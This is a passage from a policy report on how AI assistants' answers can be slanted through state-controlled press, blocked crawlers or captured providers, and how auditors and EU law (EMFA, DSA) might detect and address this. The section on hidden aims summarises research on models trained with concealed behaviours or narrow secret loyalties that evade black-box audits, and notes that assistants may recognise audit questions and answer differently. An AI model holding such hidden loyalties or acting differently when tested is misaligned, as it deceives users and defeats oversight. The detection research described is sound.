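Later tests give mixed results. In November 2025, an informal check described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found no Pravda citations, and ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026), a study for the American advocacy think tank FDD, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in October and November 2025. It found Pravda or the Russian state news agency TASS in the citations for 20% of neutral questions about the war in Ukraine.

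There were only about 20 neutral questions, so 20% is around four. Every prompt also ended with "Cite your sources", which may have produced more citations than usual. Claude cited Pravda on one of the questions, about the latest casualty figures. This could be another data void, since armies rarely publish their own losses. Siskind's headline figure, that 57% of all answers cited state-aligned propaganda, depends heavily on counting Al Jazeera as propaganda, which many researchers would dispute.

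These tests mostly concern retrieval. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined a source of training data, Common Crawl, which is a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all of them were in a single monthly release of 2 billion pages, they would be one page in 50,000. But as with Chinese state media, the share could be much higher on particular subjects.

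We don't yet know whether any model has learned from these pages. The model that DFRLab tested was trained on text collected up to December 2023, before most of the pages existed. It could reproduce an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. So a page can be in the archive without being used to train a model, perhaps because developers filter out duplicates and low-quality text. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers, but its evidence doesn't support that much certainty.

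On present evidence, a country's ordinary state media probably influence assistants more than the Pravda network does, although the network gets more attention.

### Who blocks the crawlers

Reliable publishers can widen data voids by blocking the crawlers of AI companies that don't pay them. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. AI companies can ignore the request, but the large ones mostly respect it.

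Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined these files on about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites. They found that 60.0% of the reputable sites excluded at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had risen from 23% in September 2023. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported that 79% of almost 100 top British and American news sites were blocking at least one training crawler by January 2026.

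Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, looked at OpenAI's training crawler in particular:

| News outlets | Share that block the crawler |
| --- | --- |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

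Both studies take their ratings of outlets from the same organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, so they don't confirm each other independently.

Suppose reliable outlets publish 60 articles about the retirement vote and unreliable ones publish 20. If outlets block the crawler at the rates in the table, it can collect about 27 of the reliable articles and 19 of the others. The unreliable share rises from 25% of the articles published to 42% of those the crawler can collect.

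Real training data has moved in this direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned English version of Common Crawl. Text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of the total. They don't claim that blocking caused the fall, and the comparison starts three years before OpenAI announced its crawler. The proportion of text that scored well for educational quality rose, so the decline seems to be specific to news.

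Blocking also affects retrieval. Siskind cites a survey by BuzzStream, a public relations firm, in which 71% of major news sites blocked the crawlers that fetch pages for live answers. She blames paywalls and blocking for the prominence of state media, but her test didn't measure their effect. Neither study of robots.txt looked at state outlets separately.

Carragher found that when people asked in their own language, assistants cited state-controlled outlets about as often as their web traffic would predict (1.01 times), but cited commercial outlets with similar traffic only 0.61 times as often as predicted. State media therefore gained mainly because assistants under-cited their commercial rivals. This is what we would expect if those rivals were harder for assistants to read, but Carragher didn't test that explanation, and others are possible.

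Each publisher's decision to block AI crawlers can make sense even if the combined result is bad for readers. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models this problem, with the best publishers blocking first and the remaining text getting worse. Blocking can also hurt the publisher. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that total traffic fell after publishers blocked AI crawlers, and that some publishers let the crawlers back in during 2024. Licensing deals return some reliable text to the assistants, but mostly from large publishers. State outlets don't face this dilemma, because a government that pays for a newspaper to spread its views loses nothing when an assistant repeats them for free.

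### How this differs from capturing the provider

A user may get the same slanted answer whether a government has captured the provider or only the press. The two cases differ in who is responsible, what would help, and how other assistants answer.

| | Captured provider | Captured press |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | Whoever orders the slant, and the provider that carries it out | The government that controls the text, and a provider that checks it too little |
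| Remedy | Change who controls the provider or its instructions | Filter training text, drop sites from search, add independent sources |
| Likely pattern | One provider's answers differ from its rivals', often in every language | Several providers' answers lean the same way, mostly in one language |

Hendrix reports that Waight and colleagues suspect the slant comes from how companies train models, not from deliberate manipulation. That becomes less of an excuse over time, because the researchers' results have been public since May 2026, and a provider that knows its answers favour a regime in one language is responsible if it leaves them that way.

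Independent directors or a published system prompt would do little to stop outsiders from influencing an assistant through the text it reads. A provider can quickly drop a website from its search results, but text that a model has already learned is harder to remove. Further training can probably correct the model's answers, as it did when Perplexity changed DeepSeek's, although DFRLab says that only complete retraining works. The provider still has to know which answers to correct.

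Filtering the text beforehand is safer. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data. They argue that Russian law suppresses alternative views on some subjects, so most Russian text about those subjects reflects the state's position. But someone has to decide what counts as propaganda, and a government could demand the same treatment for its opponents' newspapers. Filtering also can't supply the missing journalism. In a language with 800 state articles and 200 independent ones, paying for more independent reporting and making it available to assistants would help more than deleting the state articles.

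The pattern across assistants is useful but not conclusive. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a company's home region affects its training data, choice of languages and moderation rules all at once. DeepSeek shows how these causes can combine. Like the other models Messing tested, its V4 Pro model favours China more in Chinese than in English. But it was also the most favourable of the nine in both languages, and even in English it used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". State text in the training data could explain the gap between the languages. Chinese law and the company's own choices more likely explain why it favoured China more than the other models did in English.

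## How capture would be detected

One round of questions can't show why an assistant such as DeepSeek's favours a government. Economists had the same problem with newspapers. If a newspaper rarely mentions a minister's scandals, the government may have paid for its silence, or its editors may like the minister. Economists made progress by checking whether coverage changed when money or ownership changed.

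### What advertising bought in Argentina and Hungary

*Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) covers Argentina's four main newspapers from April 1998 to December 2007. A research assistant measured how much of each front page dealt with corruption in the national government of the day, and found 101 scandals on 970 front pages. The researchers compared this coverage with the government's monthly advertising spending in each paper.

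Governments tend to advertise in newspapers that already favor them, so simply comparing papers would mislead. Di Tella and Franceschelli therefore compared each paper with its own average under the same president and with other papers in the same month. When government advertising in a paper rose by 260,000 pesos (one standard deviation), the paper's corruption coverage fell by 0.23 of a front page that month (0.31 in an earlier draft). The estimate was more than twice as large before they adjusted for each paper's usual treatment of each president, which suggests that political sympathy explained much of the unadjusted correlation.

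They also measured coverage of scandals in the police, the church and the trade unions, and found no link with government advertising, so the papers had not simply lost interest in scandals. Papers with more government advertising still reported a scandal, and did not reliably take longer to do so, but they gave it less space. A test that recorded only whether a paper had mentioned a scandal would have missed most of the effect.

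Di Tella and Franceschelli don't claim to have proved that the government bought this treatment. The government might, for example, have avoided placing adverts next to corruption stories. Their method also can't detect a bias that all four papers share, because it measures only differences between them. A later study of 22 Argentine newspapers, *El framing de la economia en la prensa local de Argentina* (2022), found that papers with national government advertising were more likely to present national economic news positively.

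Hungary provides stronger evidence, because several outlets there gained or lost political connections on known dates. Szeidl and Szucs (2017), in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, compared where state-owned and private companies advertised. If both groups moved their advertising to a newspaper at the same time, the newspaper had probably simply become a better place to advertise.

In 2011 a business partner of Lajos Simicska, who had once been Viktor Orbán's roommate, bought the free newspaper Metropol. Within a month, state-owned companies raised Metropol's share of their newspaper advertising from 20% to 50%, while private companies hardly changed theirs. Simicska's group had bought several billboard companies in 2009. After Orbán won the 2010 election, these firms' share of state companies' billboard advertising rose from 30% to more than 80%. Billboards have no editorial line,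 so shared political values can't explain that increase.

In February 2015 Simicska and Orbán fell out. State companies cut the share of their newspaper advertising that went to Simicska's two dailies from 60% to 20%. His main paper, Magyar Nemzet, then published more about government corruption. Szeidl and Szucs searched newspaper websites for keywords from a list of scandals. The share of Magyar Nemzet's articles that mentioned a scandal rose by 1.25 percentage points relative to another right-wing daily that Simicska did not own. That increase was almost as large as the other daily's entire share, which was about 1.3%.

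The opposite happened at the news site Origo, which a group linked to an ally of Orbán bought in 2016. State companies moved their advertising to Origo, and the share of its articles that were about corruption fell by 1.65 points relative to Index, its main rival.

Advertising and coverage therefore changed together when a political connection began and when one ended. An owner's sincere beliefs could still explain part of the pattern, and in the published version of the study, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) conclude that ideology and favours both mattered. The 2017 version also estimates the transaction cost in Besley and Prat's model, finding that a dollar of advertising for a friendly outlet cost the Hungarian government about $1.90.

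### When Sinclair bought local television stations

On 1 September 2017 the Sinclair Broadcast Group, an American company with a conservative reputation, finished buying 14 local television stations, ten of which had their own news programmes. Political scientists analysed 7.4 million short transcript segments from 743 stations and compared the stations Sinclair had just bought with rivals in the same local markets.

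After the purchase, the stations gave national politics about 3 percentage points more of their airtime, an increase of roughly a quarter, and local politics about 1.5 points less. Their wording also became more like that of Republicans in Congress, by about one standard deviation of the differences between stations. They gained no viewers, so the change probably wasn't a response to what audiences wanted.

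Not all of the change in coverage at Sinclair's stations looks political. The stations also increased their coverage of scandals around Donald Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have played down. A national report can run on every station Sinclair owns, which makes it much cheaper than sending reporters to each town council. Similarly, a model provider with a new owner might switch to a cheaper search index and lose half the local newspapers it used to search, even if nobody wanted to silence them.

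The Argentine, Hungarian and American studies all look for a favour or takeover, a change in content around the same time, and a comparison group that the event did not affect. Economists call the usual calculation a difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at the suspected outlet) − (change at the comparison outlets)

Suppose an assistant's provider wins a large government contract. The share of the assistant's answers about pension reform that mention a trade union's objection falls from 50% before the contract to 42% afterwards. Over the same period, the share for other providers' assistants falls from 50% to 47%, perhaps because the union has stopped campaigning. This shared decline accounts for three points of the first assistant's eight-point fall, and the other five need a different explanation.

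### A before-and-after audit for assistants

This method requires a fixed bank of questions, asked on a regular schedule. Minici and colleagues offer a good model for collecting the answers. They named their topics after Wikipedia articles to keep the wording neutral and queried all the assistants in parallel, so that a change in the news would affect them all at nearly the same time.

The audit has to begin before anyone suspects capture, because researchers can't ask an old version of an assistant new questions once the company has withdrawn it, whereas they can still read a newspaper's old front pages years later. They should also keep a dated list of events that might give someone influence over a provider, such as public contracts, export bans, new investors, new directors and advertising deals. The list should include quarrels, since Magyar Nemzet's coverage changed when a favour stopped.

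Auditors need to choose carefully which other providers to use as the comparison group. An assistant that runs on the suspected provider's model cannot serve as a comparison. Rivals may also react to the same event. If a government punishes one provider for disobedience, the others may become more cautious, which would shrink the difference between them and hide the effect. A downloadable model gives some protection against this because researchers can keep a copy that nobody else can alter, though they would have to give it the same news articles as the other assistants.

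Auditors should ask some questions in pairs, such as "what are the main criticisms of the prime minister?" and the same question about the opposition leader. Unequal answers are weak evidence of capture, because one politician may have done more to deserve criticism, but a change in the gap is stronger evidence. Suppose an assistant lists four criticisms of each politician before its provider gets a contract, but afterwards lists two for the prime minister and still four for the opposition leader. If rival assistants still list four for each, the auditors should investigate.

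Auditors should also ask every assistant about every provider's owner, investors and largest customers. *The Spillover Effect of Media Ownership on Mainstream Media Discourse* (2025) cites evidence that newspapers write more positively about companies in their own business group than unconnected newspapers do. An assistant might mention a lawsuit against its provider's chief executive in 40% of relevant answers, while other assistants mention it in 70%. If it mentions lawsuits against rival executives as often as the other assistants do, general caution about lawsuits can't explain the gap.

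Testers should ask the same questions in several languages, because a captured press tends to slant assistants' answers slowly and mostly in one language. This pattern is only a rough guide to the source of the slant, since a government that cares only about what its own citizens read might ask a provider to alter answers in just one language.

Finally, the bank needs some questions that no patron would care about, to serve as a comparison, as the church and police scandals did in the Argentine study. If an assistant becomes less critical of football clubs and film directors as well as the government, its provider has probably made it more polite in general. The Argentine study also suggests measuring how much space an answer gives a scandal and how early the scandal appears, because an assistant could keep mentioning a scandal but reduce it to half a sentence at the end.

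### How many answers would it take?

Assistants vary their answers, so a small sample can shift by five points through luck alone. Suppose auditors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real change. If an assistant mentions the union's objection about half of the time, and d is the size of the shift written as a fraction, they need roughly:

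- 3.92/d² answers before the event and as many after it, without a comparison group;
- 7.84/d² answers from each provider in each period, with one comparison provider.

7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Comparing two providers doubles the requirement because the second provider's answers also vary by chance.

| Shift | Answers per period, no comparison | Answers per provider and period, one comparison | Total with one comparison |
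| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 390 | 780 | 3,100 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 | 12,500 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,600 | 78,400 |

Auditors would need about 12,500 answers on pensions alone to detect the five-point shift. Ten answers per request, as in Liberties' Hungarian test, can reveal only very large differences.

These figures assume that every answer is independent, which is too optimistic when auditors repeat the same question. If they ask each question m times, they need 1 + (m − 1)r times as many answers, where r is the correlation between answers to the same question after allowing for how the assistant usually answers it. With a correlation of 0.1, asking each question 10 times raises the requirement from 3,140 to about 6,000 answers, and asking each 100 times raises it to about 34,000. Auditors therefore need fewer answers if they ask many differently worded questions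 instead of repeating a few.

There are so many answers that auditors would have to use a language model to decide which ones mention the objection, and its mistakes would increase the number of answers they need. If it misclassifies 10% of the answers that mention the objection and 10% of those that don't, a five-point shift looks like a four-point one, and the number needed rises from 3,140 to 4,900.

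A larger problem is that auditors don't know in advance which topic a patron cares about, so they have to test many. Suppose they test 300 topics every month and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. They should expect 15 false alarms a month, or 180 a year, even if nobody interferes with the assistant. If three topics really have shifted by five points, the auditors will typically flag two or three of them along with about 15 others that haven't shifted, so about six in seven flags will be false.

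One solution is to require much stronger evidence for each topic. Dividing the 5% threshold by 300 keeps the chance of any false alarm in a month below 5%, but it raises the number of answers needed per topic, provider and period from 3,140 to about 8,500.

Auditors can use fewer resources by testing only the flagged topics again with new answers. On average, a second test at the same standard would leave about two of the three real shifts and fewer than one false alarm. However, auditors can't collect new "before" answers after the assistant has changed, and if they reuse the old ones, any chance error in that sample will affect both tests. They therefore need to collect a second set of answers each month and save it for retests.

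Even the first round would need about 1.9 million answers a month to test 300 topics for five-point shifts, with one suspected provider and one comparison. That is about six times as many as MJRC archived for its whole Hungarian edition. Auditors would realistically either look for ten-point shifts, which takes a quarter as many answers, or test far fewer topics.

Choosing topics in advance helps most. When a provider signs a contract with a defence ministry, auditors could list five topics on which they expect the answers to change, and test only those. They would then expect one false alarm for every four such events. Publishing the list before they look at the results would also stop them from picking topics afterwards because the answers happened to change.

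### What else could change the answers

Model updates are the most common confounder. Providers release new versions so often that almost any contract or appointment will fall close to one. Developers can often keep using the old version for a while, so auditors can put the same questions to both versions on the same day. They can also check how much earlier updates changed the answers. If the last ten moved answers about the government by between one and seven points, another five-point change is weak evidence of capture. But a shift that coincides with an update may still be deliberate, because a provider that wanted to slant its answers through alignment training would release the retrained model as an update.

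**The news changes.** If the union accepts the reform, every assistant should mention the union's objection less often. Comparing the suspected provider with others controls for most of this, as long as they all search for news equally often. Auditors can also include questions about older events that are unlikely to get much new reporting.

**Retrieval** can change even if the model doesn't. A publisher may block a crawler or sign a licence, or the AI company may adjust its rankings. Such a change could explain the sudden drop Crowe reported in ChatGPT's citations of major publishers, without anyone having captured OpenAI. Asking each question with and without web search helps locate a change. If answers shift only when the assistant searches, auditors should examine the sources. These checks still don't show whether someone lowered a newspaper's ranking to please a minister or to get rid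 of spam.

**Models may recognise tests.** An assistant that gets the same 300 political questions every evening can probably detect the audit, and it may answer more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. The company can also recognise the auditors' accounts and treat them differently. Auditors could use ordinary accounts, mix political questions with requests for recipes, and keep part of the question bank secret. They would need to replace some questions regularly but keep enough to compare results from month to month. Conversations donated by volunteers would provide a further check, because a company can't easily tell which users will later share theirs.

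**Answers tailored to particular users** are harder to detect. Suppose an assistant stops telling 5% of its users about the union's objection, perhaps those who live in a marginal constituency. The share of these users' answers that mention the objection falls from 50% to zero, but the share for all users falls by only 2.5 percentage points. Auditors with a representative sample of users would need about 12,500 answers per provider and period to detect the change, but only about 31 if they knew which users to examine. A small panel of people who differ in age, region and politics may therefore be more useful than a million additional automated questions.

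### Looking for hidden aims

A before-and-after audit can't detect capture that happened before the audit began, because nothing changes afterwards. AI safety researchers have worked on the related problem of discovering whether a model has an aim its developers have not disclosed. They plant such aims in models and test whether auditors can find them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open Meta model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a country, and most did not reveal it when asked. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

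Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts. It reliably found behaviours that appear in everyday answers, such as flattery. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model, which outsiders would not know about a real assistant.

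Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent tools that examine a model's internal activity. These tools helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. This result is encouraging for outsiders, who usually can't look inside a company's model. However, some of the best prompting tools need functions that ordinary chat apps don't have.

The scoring was generous, since each model had only one planted behaviour and at least some of the ten guesses had to be wrong. If auditors published ten suspicions about a real provider and one was correct, the other nine could do a lot of damage. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models would probably find more.

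Capture is hardest to detect when its aim is narrow. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box tests missed a planted loyalty to one politician when the auditors didn't know whom it favoured, and usually missed it even when they did. Checking the training data did identify suspicious examples.

Auditors would therefore have a better chance if they started with a list of people and organisations that might benefit from a slant, drawn from the map of the provider's owners, investors, suppliers and government customers. They could then ask the same questions about each person on the list and about several similar people with no connection to the provider. Mild answers about every finance minister would probably reflect a generally polite style, but auditors would need to explain why answers were mild only about the minister who approves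 the provider's data centres.

### Logs, staff and contracts

Statistics can't show who ordered a change in an assistant's answers, or whether anyone did. Some of the clearest evidence of newspaper capture came from documents and witnesses, such as the Peruvian intelligence chief's records of his bribes and the leaked contracts of a Hungarian ministry.

A change log is probably the most useful document a provider could keep. It would record each change to the system prompt, source ranking and alignment training, with the date, the reason, and the names of whoever requested and approved it. Auditors could then compare answers from just before and just after each change. This is much more precise than looking for changes around the date of a contract, which the company may have negotiated for months. The New York Times has already run a test of this kind using the history of Grok's published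 prompts.

A provider could falsify its log, but this would be harder if it published a short code each day, calculated from the complete log. Changing even one letter of the log would change the code. Investigators who later obtained the log could recalculate the codes and see whether someone had rewritten an old entry. This wouldn't help if the provider left an entry out, or if the entry was misleading from the start, such as one that described the demotion of three critical newspapers as "improving source quality".

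Staff can explain what such a phrase meant. They can also be mistaken, hold a grudge or know only part of what happened, so outsiders need a way to check what they say, such as an archive of answers. Suppose an engineer says that the search team lowered three newspapers in its rankings on 4 March. Auditors can compare how often the assistant cited those newspapers before and after that date. Testing this single claim instead of 300 topics almost eliminates the problem of false alarms. An archive could be worth keeping for this purpose even if monthly tests of it never found anything.

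Contracts are useful for showing who has influence over a provider and when it began, though they are unlikely to contain a clause about what an assistant may say. The signing date matters more than the announcement date, because a provider may start to please a customer before the public hears about the deal. Favours and threats can also influence a provider without any contract.

Different kinds of evidence are most convincing together. Suppose auditors think there is a 2% chance that a provider has slanted its answers on a topic. They run a test that detects 80% of real shifts and gives false alarms 5% of the time, and it comes back positive. The probability rises to about 25%, which justifies an investigation but not an accusation. Then a message leaks that would be ten times as likely to exist if someone had ordered the slant. The probability rises to about 77%, assuming the two pieces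 of evidence are independent. If the auditors ran the test only because they had already seen the message, and chose their topics to fit it, they would be counting some of the evidence twice.

### Signs and tests for each route to capture

The table shows where auditors could look first for each way of influencing an assistant. It also covers control of the press.

| Route | Earliest sign | Strongest test | Main blind spot |
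| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A government rewards or threatens one provider | A contract, ban or licence decision that affects only that provider | Mirrored questions about government and opposition before and after, with other providers as controls | Rivals that become cautious at the same time |
| A law binds every provider in a country | The text of the law or technical standard | The same questions to providers in other countries | False or one-sided answers that look complete |
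| An owner orders a slant | The owner's complaints about answers, or sudden departures of staff | Questions to every assistant about every provider's owner | Small changes spread over many model updates |
| An employee acts alone | Strange answers within hours | The change log compared with archived answers | Changes that someone reverses before the next round of questions |
| A supplier or investor applies pressure | New contract terms or greater financial dependence | Questions about the supplier and about similar companies, before and after | Pressure that predates the audit |
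| An advertiser or licensed publisher gets better treatment | The first advert or the signing of a licence | Answers about the company before and after, from accounts with and without adverts | Products and outlets that never appear in the answers |
| A state controls the press that assistants read | Few independent articles in one language | The same questions in several languages to several providers | Subjects on which no independent reporting exists in any language |

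## Who can demand the data and act on it

Anyone can archive an assistant's answers, but auditors who want its contracts, change log or ranking data need the provider's consent or a law that compels disclosure. Several EU laws can force companies to hand over information, but only the media plurality test in Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA) is specifically about pluralism, and it applies only to mergers and takeovers.

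### How the media plurality test works

Article 22 has applied since 8 August 2025. The text that the European Union adopted obliges every member state to pass rules for assessing media mergers that could have a significant impact on pluralism and editorial independence. The companies must notify the authorities in advance, or the authorities must have the power to demand the information they need. The national media regulator has to run the assessment or play a substantial part in it. It must consider:

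- the effect on public opinion and on the range of media available, including online, and the companies' other business interests;
- the safeguards for editorial independence;
- whether the companies could survive without the merger, and whether they have alternatives;
- the findings of the Commission's yearly Rule of Law Report, where relevant;
- any commitments the companies offer.

This assessment is separate from the competition review, and the EMFA doesn't settle which of them prevails if they conflict.

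If a merger is likely to affect the EU's internal market, the regulator must first consult the European Board for Media Services, which brings together the national media regulators. The regulator can depart from the Board's opinion if it explains why. If no national authority assesses such a merger or consults the Board, the Board gives its own opinion under Article 23, but it can't block the merger.

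### Would a deal with an AI company count?

To qualify, a deal must be a concentration under EU merger law, which requires a lasting change of control over a company. At least one of the parties must also be a media company or the provider of an online platform that gives access to media content.

| Deal | Lasting change of control? | Media company or platform? | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
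| OpenAI licenses a newspaper's archive | No | Yes | No |
| A model provider buys a newspaper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google buys another model provider | Yes | Yes, because Google owns YouTube | Probably |
| OpenAI and Anthropic merge | Yes | Disputed | Unclear |
| Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic without votes | Probably not | Yes, because Amazon streams video | Probably not |

The OpenAI–Anthropic case is unclear because the EMFA borrows its definition of "online platform" from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which defines search engines separately. Read literally, the test would not cover a merger between two companies that offer only assistants. In a joint statement published by the European Publishers Council, media associations asked lawmakers to include search engines explicitly, but the final definition doesn't mention them. An analysis by the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom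 still treats search engines as covered because people reach media content through them. The literal reading seems stronger, though no court has ruled on it.

Even with a broad definition, the test would not cover most of what matters for assistants. According to the same analysis, it doesn't apply to existing concentration or to a company that becomes dominant through its own growth. ChatGPT, for example, reached a billion monthly app users without OpenAI buying a newspaper. Licences and cloud contracts between AI companies and publishers, or among AI companies, rarely transfer control, so most would not trigger the test either.

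### Few countries are ready

Carlini and Stasi, writing for the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, report that in 2025 only four EU countries had rules for assessing media mergers separately, and those rules did not always fully meet Article 22. Another 16 relied on competition law alone, and the rest had special procedures for only part of the media.

According to a table that the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom updated in May 2026, Croatia, Finland, Slovenia and Sweden had passed new laws. Italy and Portugal could probably use existing ones, although Italy would have to interpret its law broadly. Denmark and Germany were partway through their reforms, ten countries had drafts, and nine had no draft. One of the nine was France, where the Council of State ruled in March that it could not compel the country to implement the EMFA.

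The new laws mostly repeat the wording of Article 22 without explaining how to apply it. The Commission is supposed to issue guidelines on the first three criteria but had not done so by the summer of 2026. In the meantime, the Media Board wrote an internal guide for its own opinions. Sweden has begun to use its law anyway. The Board's *Deliverables* page lists an opinion of 22 September 2026 on the Swedish media agency's draft assessment of Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery.

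### Ringier Hungary: the first opinion

The Board adopted its first opinion on 9 April 2026, three days before Hungary's election. The opinion concerned Indamédia's purchase of Ringier Hungary, which the companies had announced on 31 October 2025. According to Mertek's *Monitoring the implementation of the European Media Freedom Act* (2026), the Hungarian media authority should have investigated the deal and consulted the Board, but it did neither.

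The Board first had to show that the deal was likely to affect the internal market, although nearly all the readers were Hungarian. Carlini and Stasi quote its reasoning, which rested on the merged group's reach and market position, the lack of any national assessment, the wider media concentration in Hungary, and the obstacles facing other media companies there. Lacourt (2026), in *Media Board opinion on the acquisition of Ringier Hungary by Indamedia*, adds that the Board thought the missing assessment especially serious because an election was so close.

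The Media Board (2026) found that the deal for the tabloid Blikk gave Indamédia access to readers it had hardly reached before and a new position in daily newspapers. Indamédia already owned Index.hu, so the deal also made it more dominant in online news. The companies had not publicly offered any commitments to protect editors, and Hungarian law had no adequate safeguards. The Board concluded that the deal put pluralism and editorial independence at risk.

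By then Indamédia had owned the titles for more than five months. After the election, Hungary's competition authority opened a review of the completed deal, as MLex's *Indamedia-Ringier media merger faces Hungary probe after EU opinion* reports. The Board's opinion may have helped prompt the review, but the authority cited new information it had received in March. Devdiscourse's *Hungary's Media Shake-Up* reports that the authority had not reviewed the deal earlier because the revenue was too low for mandatory notification. Revenue thresholds could also miss AI deals, since an assistant may have many users in a country but earn little there.

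### Rossel and IPM: a near-monopoly without an opinion

In Belgium, the media group Rossel wanted to buy the newspapers of its rival IPM. The combined company would have about 94% of the French-language daily print press and 82% of online news in that market, according to the Board's statement, quoted in NUNS's *Daily press in French-speaking Belgium under the control of a monopoly*. Belgium had no plurality test, so its French-speaking media regulator referred the case to the Board. *Belgium's IPM-Rossel deal comes under new EU media-plurality review* (Ferrari, 2026) reported in May that the Board was working on an opinion.

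On 2 July the Board decided not to issue one and published a statement of concern instead. It called the case "essentially national in nature" and, according to MLex's *Belgium’s Rossel-IPM merger could pose media plurality risks, EU media board says* (2026), found too little evidence of effects on the internal market.

The next day the Belgian Competition Authority (2026) approved the purchase with conditions. Rossel must keep almost all the daily titles, give each the means to work independently, and limit how much content they share, except for sport. Rossel also accepted safeguards against excessive or imposed use of AI in journalists' work. An independent trustee will check that Rossel complies. The authority noted that the EMFA was outside its remit, but said the conditions also seemed to address the Board's main concerns. Journalists' representatives disagreed and considered the protections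 for editors and jobs too weak.

Market differences are hard to accept as the reason for the two decisions, because Rossel also publishes newspapers in France and had an enormous share of the Belgian market. A more convincing explanation is that Belgian authorities were already examining the merger, whereas nobody in Hungary had examined the case there. That would mean the Board steps in when national regulators fail to act. Carlini and Stasi suggest that the Board could formally take on this role, or give an opinion whenever a national regulator asks for one, but they acknowledge that the first option might exceed its legal powers.

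A merger between large model providers would meet the internal-market condition more easily, because the same assistants serve every EU country. Drawing on the Belgian conditions, a regulator might require a provider that bought a newspaper to have its assistant rank that paper by the same rules as competing newspapers, and to let a trustee inspect every change to the ranking.

### What the DSA opens up

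The DSA can apply to an assistant even when there is no merger. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

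Lawyers had disputed whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it should, because its legal status should depend on what it does for users.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, pay for independent audits and publish a register of its adverts. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites sources, because the law expressly names media pluralism among these risks. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

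Article 40(4) lets outside researchers whom a regulator has vetted request internal data to study systemic risks. They might ask how often ChatGPT cited each Hungarian newspaper every week, in Hungarian and in English. Even rough counts would be more useful than the 400 coded answers on which MJRC based its Hungarian shares. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites.

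Article 40(12) gives a wider group, including researchers at non-profits, access to data that is publicly accessible on the service. This probably helps less with an assistant than with a social network, because only the person who asked sees each answer.

The designation also has gaps. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, but ChatGPT answers many questions without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, though nobody has tested this. Companies can also object that a data request would expose trade secrets. An assistant with fewer than 45 million users is exempt from these extra duties, even if most people in a small country rely on it.

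### What the DMA and the AI Act add

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) mostly helps competitors, not researchers. It limits what very large companies designated as "gatekeepers" may do and can make them share data with rivals. Search Engine Journal reports that, under a July 2026 decision, chatbots with search functions can qualify for Google's search data if they meet the DMA's definition of a search engine. This could make it cheaper to build a new assistant with its own retrieval, and so improve external pluralism. ChatGPT could also become a gatekeeper, but only if OpenAI met separate, stricter criteria.

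Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand technical documents from providers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations of the models, but outside researchers get no comparable right. Çetin and colleagues describe a gap between the AI Act, which treats a model as a product that should be safe before release, and the DSA, which was written for services that carry other people's content. An assistant's answers fit neither description well. Çetin and colleagues recommend applying DSA-style oversight to AI search, whether it appears in a search engine or in a separate app.

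No EU law clearly requires a provider to keep a change log. The Commission could ask for such records when it examines how OpenAI manages its risks, but it can't obtain them if OpenAI hasn't kept them.

### Germany's limits and Britain's discretion

Germany can act against a broadcaster that grows too powerful without merging, because its 30% limit applies to audience share. For now, the limit directly covers only television. The German states have agreed on a ninth amendment to their media treaty that would overhaul the concentration rules and bring them closer to the EMFA, but every state has to ratify it first.

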